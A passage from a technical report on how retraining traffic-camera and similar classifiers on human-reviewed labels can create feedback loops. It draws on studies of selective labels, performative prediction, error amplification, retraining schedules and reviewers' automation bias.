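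The correction they proved is surprisingly simple. When the officer finds a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. For areas A and B, the chances of adding a ball each day are:

- for A: (share of A balls) × (crime rate in A) × (share of B balls)
- for B: (share of B balls) × (crime rate in B) × (share of A balls)

Both lines contain the same shares of balls, so the ratio between the two chances depends only on the crime rates, and the urn settles at the right proportions. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in area A, the rule discards 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in B. Keeping every record and weighting it in inverse proportion to the patrol rate has the same effect on average. Giving an audited image a weight of 100 follows the same principle.

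The correction worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, though the system's predictions were still noisy. The correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues say it might fail otherwise. It also requires officers to visit both areas at least occasionally.

A camera programme would risk the same loop if it sent its trailers to the sites with the most past fines. It could avoid most of the problem by comparing offences per vehicle photographed instead of total offences, and by occasionally sending a trailer to a site with a low rate. But if drivers at one site mostly hold their phones in their laps, the measured rate there will be too low no matter how often the trailer visits.

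### When drivers react to the model

Drivers may also change their behaviour because of the cameras. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They studied what happens when engineers repeatedly retrain a model on the behaviour its previous version produced. The process settles if it reaches a stable model, which further retraining leaves unchanged.

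Their main result depends on three quantities. ε measures how strongly people's behaviour shifts when the model changes, β how sharply the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ how quickly the fit worsens as the model moves away from the best one. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so repeated retraining approaches the stable model if that number is below 1. At 0.5, five rounds reduce the distance to at most about 3 per cent of what it was.

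If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. In the paper's simplest example, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen if drivers moved their phones to their laps whenever the cameras got better at catching phones held to the ear, and moved them back when engineers retrained for laps, so that each new version was good at catching a habit drivers had already dropped.

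The guarantee may not cover camera software in any case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of its mathematical conditions fails. One condition, strong convexity, requires the training objective to have a single bowl-shaped minimum, and the objectives used to train neural networks generally don't. A neural network might still settle in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

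A model that has settled also isn't necessarily accurate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under further conditions the stable model is close to the best one when people react only weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining reliably settles on the worst model available. A department whose model stops changing from one version to the next shouldn't take that as evidence that it has found most offences.

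Selective labels make it harder to interpret how drivers react to enforcement. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 drivers who held phones to their ears start holding them in their laps. There are still 2,000 offences a week, but the original model now flags 630 ear cases and 130 lap cases. Confirmed offences drop by 24 per cent, from 1,000 to 760, and recall falls from 50 to 38 per cent. The department would see fewer offences and might reasonably conclude that the cameras had reduced phone use, when they had only led some drivers to hold their phones in their laps.

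### When a loop does improve the model

A loop without random audits can still improve recall if the misses look enough like the offences the model already catches. A model might miss some phones only because the pictures are slightly blurred. Training on confirmed cases could then help it recognise blurred phones too, since they share most features with sharp ones. This is probably common when a system is new and its errors are fairly crude. The loop is unlikely to help with phones in laps if the model hardly ever flags them.

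To correct misses of that sort, engineers need to give every kind of image a known chance of getting a human label, then weight each labeled image by the inverse of that chance, in training and in tests on fresh samples. The labels also have to be very accurate, because a weight of 100 multiplies the effect of a reviewer's mistake as much as that of a correctly identified miss.

Timing can be the hardest condition to meet. When misses are rare, auditors may need a year of samples to find a handful, while drivers can change their habits in a few weeks. By then, the examples might show a way of holding phones that few drivers still use. Staged photographs and temporary low thresholds are quicker, but only if someone already knows what to look for.

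### Whether reviewed false alarms are enough to prevent wrong fines

A department whose only aim is to avoid fining innocent people might reply that it can accept misses. It needs to learn about false alarms, and case reviewers see all of those.

This is correct for measuring precision. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that selective checking leaves a test's predictive values unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets checked. Precision is one of these values, but an estimate of it could still be wrong if staff skipped some flagged images for other reasons, such as poor light.

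The reply is weaker for training. Wrong fines come from false alarms that reviewers mistakenly approve, and these enter the training data as confirmed offences. If reviewers approve 1 in 100 of the 320 false alarms on the invented road, about three innocent drivers get fined, and retraining teaches the model to flag more pictures like theirs. Learning from the other 317, which reviewers reject, should still help, since halving false alarms would roughly halve wrong fines. But correcting the three wrong labels would require someone to recheck a sample of approved cases or use the results of appeals.

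Reducing false alarms can also increase misses. Reviewers may reject hundreds of images of wallets in laps while confirming only a few of phones there, and a model that learns from both may stop flagging dark objects in laps. This would reduce wrong fines, but the model would also catch fewer drivers with phones in their laps.

Raising the threshold also reduces wrong fines but misses more offenders. A department that cared only about avoiding wrong fines would do best to switch the cameras off. In practice, departments also want to catch some minimum share of offenders, and they can't tell whether they are doing so without checking rejected images.

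## Experiments that retrain models again and again

Theory shows that retraining on selective labels can make a model worse, but not how fast this happens or how much retraining helps when the labels are good. Researchers have studied both questions with computer experiments. They take a dataset in which they know every answer, hide some answers from the model, and retrain it many times. They know the hidden answers, so they can count errors that would go undetected in a real programme. The experiments use photographs, hospital records and short texts instead of traffic images, so some results apply to cameras better than others.

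### Mixing human labels with the model's own answers

A camera programme trains on its model's own answers if engineers label every unflagged image "no offence", or if reviewers approve whatever the software suggests. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this kind of loop in *Data Feedback Loops*. They first trained a model on human labels. In each later round they added m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the current model, then trained a new model from scratch on everything collected so far.

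They measured bias as the gap between how often the model gives a certain answer and how often that answer appears in the human data. This gap doesn't have to keep growing. Suppose each new model's rate differs from the rate in its own training data by at most δ on average, and δ doesn't rise as the dataset grows. The gap can then never exceed:

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

If the model supplies half of the new labels, the multiplier is 2, and if it supplies 80 per cent, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier would be 100 for a camera programme that treated unflagged images as innocent and had auditors relabel a random 1 per cent of the new images. The formula requires human labels from a random sample, so case reviews of flagged images would not lower the multiplier.

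Whether δ is small depends on how the model labels ambiguous examples. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs that don't show whether hospital staff are doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the training examples are nurses, a model that always picks the more likely label will label everyone a nurse, and the next training set will contain too many nurses. A model that picks "nurse" two-thirds of the time will keep the original balance. Dark objects in laps could cause the same problem if the picture doesn't show whether they are phones or wallets.

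In the first experiment, half of the images showed dogs. The dataset started with 50,000 human-labelled images and grew by 5,000 a round for 90 rounds. When the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, its share of "dog" answers grew by 0.8 percentage points, but its overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points. When people supplied half of the new labels, the share grew by only 0.3 points and accuracy improved by 2.4. Accuracy rose because the dataset became ten times larger, even though some of its labels were wrong. A department that tracked only overall accuracy would have seen steady progress in both cases and missed the growing bias.

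The second experiment went much worse. The model described people in photographs of everyday activities, and the researchers looked at activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were women. The first model already answered "female" 90 per cent of the time, so δ was about 20 points. Even with a multiplier of 2, the formula allows the bias to grow by 40 points. That would take the rate past 100 per cent, so the formula offers no protection. After 16 rounds, the model answered "female" 97 per cent of the time when it supplied most of the new labels, and 95 per cent when people supplied half. For activities with more men, its answers drifted towards "male" in the same way.

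Retraining a model on its own predictions can still help. Ingram (2020), in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, found that models retrained on carefully chosen predictions generally did better on new data than models that never updated. This fits the dog experiment, in which the extra data helped more than their errors hurt. The risk is greater when the first model already strongly favours one answer, as a camera model does if it hardly ever flags phones in laps.

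### When a false alarm becomes a training label

People's labels can be wrong too, particularly if the model influenced them. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, using intensive-care records and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 48 hours. If the model wrongly predicts a death and the doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient may then die, and the prediction will look correct in the hospital's records. A case reviewer who approves a picture of a wallet adds a similar error to a camera's training data.

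The researchers trained the model on records from 1996 to 1998, then updated it each year and tested it on the following year's patients, up to 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changed the recorded outcome. The model got worse over time, but it could appear stable or even seem to improve when judged by the recorded labels, because those labels counted its false alarms as correct.

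The threshold with the best initial F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, raised false alarms for 19 per cent of the patients who would have survived. A threshold with a slightly lower score cut this to 9 per cent, and later versions of the model that used it were better on average after 2002. Large neural networks also deteriorated faster than simple models when false alarms were common, because they were better at memorising wrong labels.

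The most encouraging result for camera programmes is that the model held up considerably better when simulated people corrected its labels than when its threshold was raised. In one version of the experiment, the model raised false alarms for 20 per cent of survivors, and the simulated people corrected half of the resulting labels. In another, a higher threshold reduced the false alarms to 10 per cent and nobody corrected anything. Both versions began with about the same number of wrong labels. Adam and colleagues explain that raising the threshold removes only the borderline errors, while the simulated people corrected errors of every kind, including those the model made with high confidence.

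Real reviewers may not manage this. The simulation chose which errors to correct at random, but a reviewer is probably more likely to approve a convincing false alarm, and those errors harm the next version most.

Adam and colleagues also tried three automatic alternatives to human review for finding the corrupted labels, but none did better than chance on a set of credit records. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to exclude from retraining every case the model had flagged. A camera programme could hardly do that, because nearly all of its confirmed offences come from flagged images.

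### When a correct warning changes the outcome

Hospital models can also get worse with retraining because their warnings are effective. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger and treatment saves the patient, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived, and the next version learns that similar patients are safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem that a score already in use affects the outcomes engineers use to build its replacement.

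In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, after a single retraining. A new model for predicting deaths, built after a kidney-injury model had been in use, lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity, so interventions prompted by one model can spoil another model's training data.

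Later evidence from a hospital suggests the damage can be much smaller. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and read the charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert had prevented harm. They then simulated retraining at a range of such rates, of which 10 per cent best matched the hospital, and found that each update changed the model's AUC by less than 2 per cent. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The losses added up over repeated updates, but leaving out patients who had an alert and no bad outcome seemed to reduce them.

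This problem mostly doesn't apply to traffic cameras. A reviewer sees the picture after the driver has held the phone, so a fine can't change what it shows. Fines can change how people drive later, and therefore which pictures arrive, but they don't make the labels wrong. The false-alarm experiment is therefore a better guide to cameras than Vaid's.

### A loop with a 5 per cent random audit

The experiment closest to a weekly audit is in the December 2026 paper by Brom and Weigang, whose work on thresholds came up earlier. Their model reads a short request to a voice assistant and chooses one of five possible meanings. It decides alone when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to a person. At least 95 per cent of the decisions it makes alone are supposed to be right.

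People label every case the model sends them, plus a random 5 per cent of the cases it decides alone. These two sources of labels resemble case review and a random audit of unflagged images. Each batch of 500 cases yields about 25 audit labels. Only these can show how often the model is wrong on the cases it decides alone, because the cases it sends to people are harder and would overstate its error rate.

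The loop applies three rules:

- When to retrain. After each batch, the loop works out the probability that the model's accuracy has fallen below 95 per cent, giving older audit labels less weight. It retrains when that probability reaches 99 per cent. With 25 audit labels and no earlier record, this takes four errors, since three give a probability of only 96 per cent.
- When to promote the new model. Both versions answer a set of recent labelled cases that the engineers kept out of training. Only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong count. If there are ten of these, the new version has to win nine before it replaces the old one.
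- Where to put the threshold. The loop picks the lowest threshold at which a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy still reaches 95 per cent. At the usual level of caution, even a model with no errors needs 58 labelled cases above the threshold to qualify.

The researchers compared this loop with eight alternatives. One never changed anything, and another retrained after every 3,000 cases. Three used standard drift alarms, which trigger retraining when audited errors become more frequent. The remaining three never retrained the model. One re-estimated its accuracy at each level of confidence, one rechecked the threshold after every batch using a strict statistical test, and one adjusted the threshold in small steps.

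They then changed the incoming cases in one of three ways. In the first, five topics missing from the original training data began to appear, as when drivers adopt a new way of holding their phones. In the second, the language switched from Portuguese to English. In the third, two pairs of meanings swapped labels, as if a change in the law had made one way of wearing a seatbelt legal and another illegal. The new topics lowered the accuracy of the unchanged model's own decisions by 6 points, and the swapped labels by 9.5. Changing the language made almost no difference.

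Each run had 9,000 cases, with the change starting between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. Each of the nine methods had 60 runs for each kind of change and 30 with no change. The cost in the table counts each human review as 1 and each wrong decision the model made alone as 10. A missed batch is one in which the model's true accuracy fell below 95 per cent after the change.

| Method | Cost per case, new topics | Missed batches | Cost per case, swapped labels | Missed batches |
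|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change anything | 0.920 | 94% | 0.883 | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 cases | 0.720 | 83% | 0.806 | 62% |
| Retrain on a standard alarm (DDM) | 0.843 | 91% | 0.838 | 65% |
| The three-rule loop | 0.764 | 86% | 0.825 | 93% |
| Re-estimate accuracy only | 0.742 | 57% | 0.781 | 38% |
| Recheck the threshold every batch | 0.668 | 37% | 0.773 | 21% |

Brom and Weigang preregistered their main claim, fixing the claim and its test before they ran the experiment. In at least two of the three kinds of change, the loop had to cost less than retraining every 3,000 cases, the best alternative from the tuning stage. It also had to avoid missing many more batches or retraining more often when nothing had changed. The loop cost less only after the change of language, so the experiment did not support the claim.

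### Why rechecking the threshold did better

The loop was too slow to retrain. Its first retraining typically came 1,924 cases after the new topics appeared and 2,792 cases after the labels were swapped, a delay of about four to six weeks if each batch were a week's work. Twenty-five audit labels a batch are too few to show quickly that accuracy has dropped, especially when the loop requires 99 per cent confidence. A programme with a small weekly audit should expect a similar delay.

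Rechecking the threshold helps sooner because the model doesn't have to improve first. When accuracy falls, the threshold goes up and more cases go to people. This lets through fewer wrong decisions but requires more human labels. With new topics, the loop used 110 human labels per 1,000 cases and let through about 65 wrong decisions, while rechecking used 302 labels and let through about 37. With swapped labels, the loop used 133 labels and let through about 69 wrong decisions, while rechecking used 572 labels and let through about 20.

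The decisions became more accurate, but the model did not. More than half of the cases went to a person or an auditor after the labels were swapped, so a camera programme that copied this method would need many reviewers in reserve. Even this method missed 37 per cent of the batches when new topics appeared, and the researchers conclude that a person should decide what to do about a change of that size. Rechecking's advantage over the loop is less certain than the failure of the main claim, because the comparison was exploratory and rechecking had come last in the shorter tuning runs.

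In another test, typing errors rose and fell in a cycle that repeated every four batches. Rechecking missed under 1 per cent of batches, compared with 45 per cent for the loop and 44 per cent for regular retraining. Camera images may change in similar cycles, for example with low sun and heavier coats in winter, and engineers may not finish retraining a model for winter until spring.

The loop's other two rules also caused problems. Promoting every retrained model would have lowered the cost, so the promotion rule was rejecting useful versions. The threshold rule was the weakest part, because it relied on recent labels that came mostly from hard cases. Brom and Weigang tried two repairs recommended earlier in this report. Choosing the threshold on cases the new model hadn't trained on reduced missed batches by 9 points when new topics appeared. Giving each audited case more weight, to offset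 its 1 in 20 chance of selection, reduced them by 18 points when labels were swapped, and also lowered the cost. Neither repair clearly helped with the other kind of change. Combining both with a stricter search for the threshold removed the benefit for swapped labels, perhaps because too few usable labels were left.

The loop did better when changes were mild. On real news headlines from 2012 to 2022, it had the lowest average cost in nine of ten year-to-year transitions. In the tenth, where the unchanged model lost the most accuracy, rechecking the threshold had the lowest cost. The planned test used only the five transitions that clearly harmed the unchanged model, and showed no reliable difference between the loop and regular retraining.

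### Correcting ten answers at a time

Retraining did improve the model in Brom and Weigang's experiment, since regular retraining cost less than leaving it alone after both harmful changes. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested corrections more directly in *Improving Classification Performance With Human Feedback*. They had language models classify texts, corrected ten wrong answers, retrained the models, and repeated the process until they had 150 labels.

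The benefits varied by model and dataset. In a test that involved sorting messages to a bank into 77 types, a small model called SetFit rose from 19 per cent accuracy with 30 labels to 54 per cent with 150. A version of GPT-3.5 rose from 75 per cent with 30 labels to 83 per cent with 50, but was at 77 per cent with 150. On Amazon reviews, GPT-3.5 rose from 49 per cent with 20 labels to 71 per cent with 100, then fell to 64 per cent with 150. Corrections probably help most when a model starts with low accuracy on the task. A camera model already trained on millions of images is more like GPT-3.5 in the bank test.

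The method also inflates the results slightly. After each round, the researchers moved the ten corrected texts from the test set to the training set, which removed ten wrong answers from the score. For SetFit, this accounts for little more than 1 point of the 35-point gain because the bank test had about 2,000 messages, but the effect would be larger in a small test set. The researchers also did not compare the corrections with ten labels chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't show that learning from mistakes works better than learning from any new examples.

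A bigger difference from road enforcement is that Chung and colleagues knew the right answer for every text, so they could pick wrong answers of any kind, including the equivalent of the misses that case reviewers never see.

Deployed systems rarely provide such a clear before-and-after test. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (Loop, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the software company SAP that sorts customers' comments into ten topics. Two people continually check and correct its answers, and engineers retrain it on batches of the new labels. The training set has grown from 2,756 comments to 8,757. The current model's F1 scores range from 0.49 for the catch-all "Other" to 0.82 for licensing, but the paper gives no scores from before the corrections began.

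The improvement the paper does measure came from replacing the component that turns comments into numbers with a newer one, which raised the overall F1 score by about 25 per cent on the same labelled data. If the paper had reported only scores from before and after both this change and the human corrections, readers could easily have credited the corrections with all of the improvement.

### How often to retrain

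Retraining helps much more when the correct answer to every case eventually becomes known. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital to study a model that estimated how many children would need a bed each day. They replayed five years of visits with different retraining schedules and measured the average daily gap between the beds predicted and the beds needed.

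| Retraining schedule | Average daily error in beds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

At a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day, the model's error without retraining grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly and needed a quarter of the computing. The AUC hardly differed between most schedules, so a team that monitored only the AUC would have missed most of the deterioration. The model still ranked children fairly well by risk but increasingly underestimated how many would be admitted.

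These results are probably close to the best a camera programme could achieve. The hospital records whether each child was admitted, regardless of the model's prediction, so there are no selective labels. The model also ran only on past records, so it could not influence any doctor.

A second simulation, at a general hospital in the Perth area, found no benefit from retraining every three months rather than every six. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, reported an average error of 4.5 beds a day with retraining every three months, 4.0 with retraining every six, and 7.4 without retraining. Together the two studies suggest that a programme can wait a few weeks or months between updates, and that the quality of its labels matters more than whether it retrains every week.

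Frequent retraining can do harm. When the language changed in Brom and Weigang's experiment, the unchanged model missed only 3 per cent of batches, but the one retrained every 3,000 cases missed 26 per cent. Retraining on a trigger avoids some needless updates. On runs with no change at all, the three-rule loop never retrained the model, while the regular schedule retrained it three times and cost about 11 per cent more. The case for a trigger is stronger when retraining is expensive. When the researchers counted each retraining as equal to 50 reviews, they could no longer detect a difference between the loop and the regular schedule after the two harmful changes.

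Evidence from models in use also suggests that a single update schedule won't suit every system. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* tracked two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one for readmissions and one for suicidal behaviour, and found that their predicted case numbers drifted from the real numbers in different patterns. Change can also be too sudden for a yearly update to help. ACP Internist describes how the first wave of COVID-19 altered sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off.

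### How much of the past to keep

Each retraining also requires deciding whether to reuse old data. A neural network trained only on new examples can lose what it learned from earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A camera model retrained on a month of images of phones in laps might become worse at spotting phones held to the ear. The usual remedy, called replay, is to mix some of the old examples in with the new. Brom and Weigang trained each new version on the latest 4,000 labelled cases with a 20 per cent replay of the original training data. They used the same replay for every method that retrained, so the experiment doesn't show how much replay helped.

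Keeping old data also protects against bad new labels. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did no extra harm if the engineers kept all the data, but did more harm if they kept only the most recent. Suppose 18 per cent of new labels are wrong. If the training set is half clean old examples and half new ones, 9 per cent of its labels are wrong. Once all the old examples have gone, 18 per cent are wrong, and each later version is trained on the previous version's mistakes.

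But old data can also keep a model from adapting to recent changes. The general hospital's model retrained on every record since 2016, and its bed error still rose over the six years. The researchers suggest that recent changes made up too small a part of such a large training set. Discounting old labels faster also helped in Brom and Weigang's experiment. In the method that only re-estimated accuracy, the original setting gave labels from five batches ago 59 per cent of their initial weight. Reducing this to 33 per cent cut missed batches from 57 to 26 per cent with new topics, and from 38 to 22 per cent with swapped labels. It also made the method slightly more expensive when nothing harmful had changed.

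These findings are compatible if the right amount of forgetting depends on how much engineers can trust the new labels. The hospitals and the experiment with requests had reliable new labels, so giving them more weight helped. In the intensive-care simulation, the new labels contained the model's own errors, and the old data diluted those errors. A camera programme probably has both kinds of label. It could give carefully checked audit labels a lot of weight and keep a permanent set of older examples to balance the routine case reviews, as long as privacy law allows it to keep the images. The older examples would stop helping if the law being enforced changed, because their labels would be wrong and would teach the model the old rule.

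### Simulated people and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments replace people with simple assumptions. The people in Brom and Weigang's loop are never wrong, tired or late. Adam and colleagues' reviewers correct a fixed share of errors at random. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the kinds of images never change, so they leave out how people react to the model. Drivers, for example, can learn where a camera is and hold their phones lower.

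Small departures from these assumptions can matter. Suppose a model is right in 97 per cent of the cases it decides alone, but auditors mistakenly mark 3 in every 100 correct decisions as errors. Its measured accuracy would be about 94 per cent. A loop with a 95 per cent target would eventually retrain the model even though it already met the target, and would do so partly on the auditors' mistakes.

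More real trials would help, but they are scarce. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* notes that hospitals still make limited use of models like these, and a hospital that does use one can't easily compare the same year with and without retraining. Colacci and colleagues came closest to a real trial. They asked clinicians what they had done after each alert and used the answers in the simulation.

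A camera programme could do the same by having some reviewers judge a sample of images without knowing whether the software had flagged them. If they approved fewer false alarms than reviewers who knew, the difference would show how much the software was influencing its own training labels. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid similarly recommends that health systems keep track of the people whom predictions have affected. For cameras, that would mean recording with every label whether the reviewer had seen the software's answer first.

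## Experiments on the accuracy of human reviewers

Real reviewers, unlike simulated ones, look at thousands of similar pictures, few of which show an offence. They also usually know how the software classified each picture. Researchers have tested how the rarity of targets and knowledge of the software's result affect judgement, mostly using images of luggage and medical scans. The results matter here because models are retrained on reviewers' decisions as if they were correct.

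### Rare targets are easy to overlook

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search artificial images of luggage for target objects. The volunteers overlooked about 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners examined five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set but the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

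*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, in which about 1 case in 100 had cancer. The radiologists overlooked 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory and overlooked 12 per cent. They knew the second session was an experiment, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. But all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers overlooked in the clinic, so those seven were visible on the X-rays.

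*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects. The effect may also depend on difficulty. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no prevalence effect even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Spotting a phone at a driver's ear may be similarly easy, though spotting one in the lap is probably harder.

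The less precise the model, the rarer offences seem to case reviewers. In Queensland the contractor's staff passed on about 5 per cent of flagged cases, so they mostly saw innocent drivers. This makes them more likely to reject real offences, which could then enter the training data as "no offence". The revenue office approved 83 per cent of the cases it received, so its reviewers may be more likely to approve cases with no offence. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier (2010) quotes an experiment in which people reported more targets that weren't there when 98 per cent of simulated bags contained one.

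Auditors who search rejected images have the hardest job, because offences are rarest among them. Suppose they check every unflagged vehicle on the invented road and overlook 30 per cent of the 20 offences the system missed. They would count 14 and estimate recall at 85 per cent instead of 80.

People can overlook a rare type of target even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game about airport security. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to recognise. Still, reviewers who see many drivers holding phones to their ears could easily overlook a phone held in an unusual way, and these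 unusual cases are the most useful for correcting the model.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they were right makes the effect larger. They suggest this is because most of the messages confirm that nothing was there. When people sort images into categories without feedback, they sometimes do the reverse and widen a category as examples of it become rare. Camera reviewers who did this would start accepting wallets as phones when phone use fell, but researchers have not reliably found this widening in search tasks.

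### Accepting the model's mistakes

The best-known experiment on automation bias in image review is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

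| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, which is the nearest equivalent of a false alarm. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

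In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Where the software had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers were sure that the vessel was healthy in 63 per cent of readings without the software but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers were sure in 63 per cent of readings both times. But the group as a whole found more of the aneurysms with the software, 97 per cent compared with 88 per cent, and took about a quarter less time.

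Some groups seem to resist the bias better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public to identify a military target. After answering, participants received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were better than the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain the difference, though the experiment couldn't prove it.

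*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. A second person reviewing a camera's images could therefore be swayed by the first reviewer's decision as well as by the software's.

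In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied the work that produces training labels. They asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some workers only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to supply the right ones. Having to supply corrections made workers more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

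This result is a problem for camera programmes, whose engineers need reviewers' reasons for rejecting images. A form that asks for reasons only after a rejection makes approval the easier choice. Asking for a reason after every decision would remove this difference in effort, but it would slow reviews.

Researchers also measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses how often participants agreed with the AI, which also rises when people accept good advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counts only answers that matched a wrong suggestion. A camera programme would need this stricter count, because a high approval rate could mean that the model had good precision.

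### When two reviewers make the same mistake

When a reviewer accepts the model's mistaken flag on a picture of a wallet, the reviewer's label confirms the error. A second reviewer should catch many of these errors, but only if the two reviewers tend to make mistakes on different pictures.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 5 per cent of false alarms, and a case goes ahead only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, both accept 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent. More generally:

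share of false alarms that both accept = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Here p is each reviewer's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both reviewers always accept the same false alarms. The table assumes 10,000 false alarms and 2,500 real offences, the same ratio as on the invented road. It also assumes that reviewers confirm every real offence.

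| Correlation (ρ) | False alarms approved | Share of confirmed "offences" that are wrong | Agreement on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.2 | 120 | 4.6% | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 263 | 9.5% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 500 | 16.7% | 100% |

A modest correlation of 0.2 makes wrong approvals almost five times as common. The reviewers also agree more often as their labels get worse, so agreement would mislead a manager who used it to measure quality. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the quality of labels when several people have seen the same suggestion.

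Showing both reviewers the software's answer can lead them to make the same errors. So can the picture itself, since a wallet held to the ear might look like a phone to almost anyone. Experiments that show people the same display twice give mixed evidence on how common such pictures are. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe earlier work on a simple letter search in which errors were largely random, so a second look would often have found the target. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that in some displays people missed the same target twice in 12.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 6.8 per cent expected by chance.

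Errors harm retraining most when both reviewers make them. If both mistake a wallet for a phone, there is no disagreement to show the programme that the label is doubtful, and the picture looks like a reliable example of a phone.

### Which remedies have measured benefits

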